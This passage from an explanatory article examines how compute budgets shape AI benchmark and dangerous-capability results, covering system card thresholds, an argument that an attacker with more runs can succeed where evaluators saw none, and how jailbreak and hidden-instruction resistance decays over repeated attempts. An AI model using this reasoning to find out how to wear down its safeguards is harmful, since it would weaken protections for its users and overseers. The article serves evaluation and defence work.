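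Readers also lose a single number that they can remember and sort by, and a buyer comparing 30 models can't study 30 curves on every benchmark. But a report can briefly state the budget and slope with each score, such as "62% at 32 million tokens, gaining 2 points per doubling". A single column of scores leaves out little if the curves are flat or keep the same order throughout, but its ranking is misleading if they cross.

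#### What developers publish

Developers' current practice falls between the two. According to claudefa.st, a site about Claude, Anthropic launched Fable 5.1 with four charts that plotted each model's score against average cost per task, as a curve from low to maximum effort. One table gave a single score per benchmark at each model's best published setting.

The benchmark table on the product page for the next version, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, has single scores without costs or token counts. Most scores come from each model's highest available effort, but on FrontierCode 2.0, Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% at extra-high effort and Gemini 4 Carbon scored 41.1% at medium. The labels don't show how much compute either model used or what Gemini would have scored with more. On CyScenarioBench, different laboratories' scores come from different tasks, so readers can't make a paired comparison.

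A model doesn't always score best at its highest effort setting. According to a correction to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5, the model did best on Vending-Bench, a simulated vending-machine business, at high effort rather than maximum effort. A table showing only maximum-effort scores would have left out its best result.

### Which budget a safety test should use

Developers use dangerous-capability tests to decide which safeguards a model needs. If a model carries out an attack on a small budget, testing it with a larger one can't change that finding, but a failure holds only for the budget and methods tested.

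OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) concludes that Astra reached the company's Critical threshold, the most severe level, in cybersecurity. In biology, Astra scored below the indicative Critical thresholds on all four current tests, and OpenAI decided that Critical safeguards weren't needed there. On one of these tests, which asks a model to predict how well altered virus shells will assemble, Astra scored 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600. OpenAI acknowledges that such results are a lower bound and that longer runs could show more capability. The written descriptions of the four tests give no token budgets, so a reader can't judge how much longer a run would have to be to reach the threshold. A second run at ten times the budget would at least show whether the gap narrows with more compute.

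Testing methods also differ between kinds of risk. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared what developers had disclosed by July 2025. One developer allowed 12 attempts at hacking challenges but often only one at tests of AI self-improvement. For multiple-choice questions on biological risk, it took the most common of 32 answers. Several other developers disclosed nothing about such methods.

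#### Why an evaluator can't simply match the attacker

Suppose an evaluator runs a model *n* times on an attack and it fails every time. At 95% confidence, the success rate per run could still be as high as the *p* that satisfies (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05. For 50 runs, that is 5.8%. An attacker who can afford *m* times as many independent runs would then fail every time with probability 0.05^*m*, so the chance of at least one success could be as high as

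1 − 0.05^*m*

| Attacker's runs compared with the evaluator's | Highest chance of a success that the test leaves open |
|---|---|
| One hundredth as many | 3% |
| One tenth as many | 26% |
| Equal | 95% |
| Twice as many | 99.75% |

These are upper limits, and the true chance may be zero. But to bring the limit down to 3%, an evaluator would need 100 times as many runs as the attacker, which is not feasible when the attacker is a state with $10 million to spend. The evaluator therefore has to learn something from failed runs. AISI does this on The Last Ones by scoring each of the attack's 32 steps, so a failed run that completes 20 steps still counts as a warning.

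Partial credit also reduces a weakness in what AISI calls "minimum informative budgets", which it is trying to define by checking whether a model stops reaching new tasks as its budget grows. No model completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens, so a tester who counted only completed attacks would have seen a score of zero at both 10 and 20 million tokens and might have stopped too soon. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports that performance on this range and a smaller industrial one rose steadily with the logarithm of compute, without a plateau.

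The tested range should extend to the largest budget an attacker could afford. McFadyen and colleagues point out that low budgets also matter for a model that anyone can use, because they show what people with few resources could do. A model that reaches a capability for $20 poses a different threat from one that needs $2 million, even if both have the same maximum score. As prices fall, more people can afford the expensive capabilities, so a safety case based on today's costs needs a review date.

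When an evaluator can't match the attacker's compute budget, the most defensible option is to run a few of the hardest tasks at the largest budget it can manage and the rest at smaller ones. If scores are still rising at the largest budget tested, the evaluator shouldn't treat a score below the danger threshold as evidence of safety. The developer could then add safeguards before the model crosses the threshold, but this risks restricting a model that would never have crossed it. Some tests already use large stated budgets. Onyx Digital's *It was in the system card* reports that the system card for Claude Opus 5 includes AISI's results on three simulated networks at 100 million tokens per attempt.

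Tests of safeguards need a budget axis for the same reason. OpenAI reports how well Astra resists jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around its refusals, as a function of the number of attempts an attacker makes. The model succeeds only if it withstands every attempt. In OpenAI's separate tests of malicious instructions hidden in outside content, the share of attacks resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with Astra. If attempts were independent and equally likely to work, the chance of resisting 100 in a row would rise from 2% to 81%. The chance of resisting 3,000 in a row would be below 1% in both cases. A persistent attacker who learns from each failure could succeed sooner.
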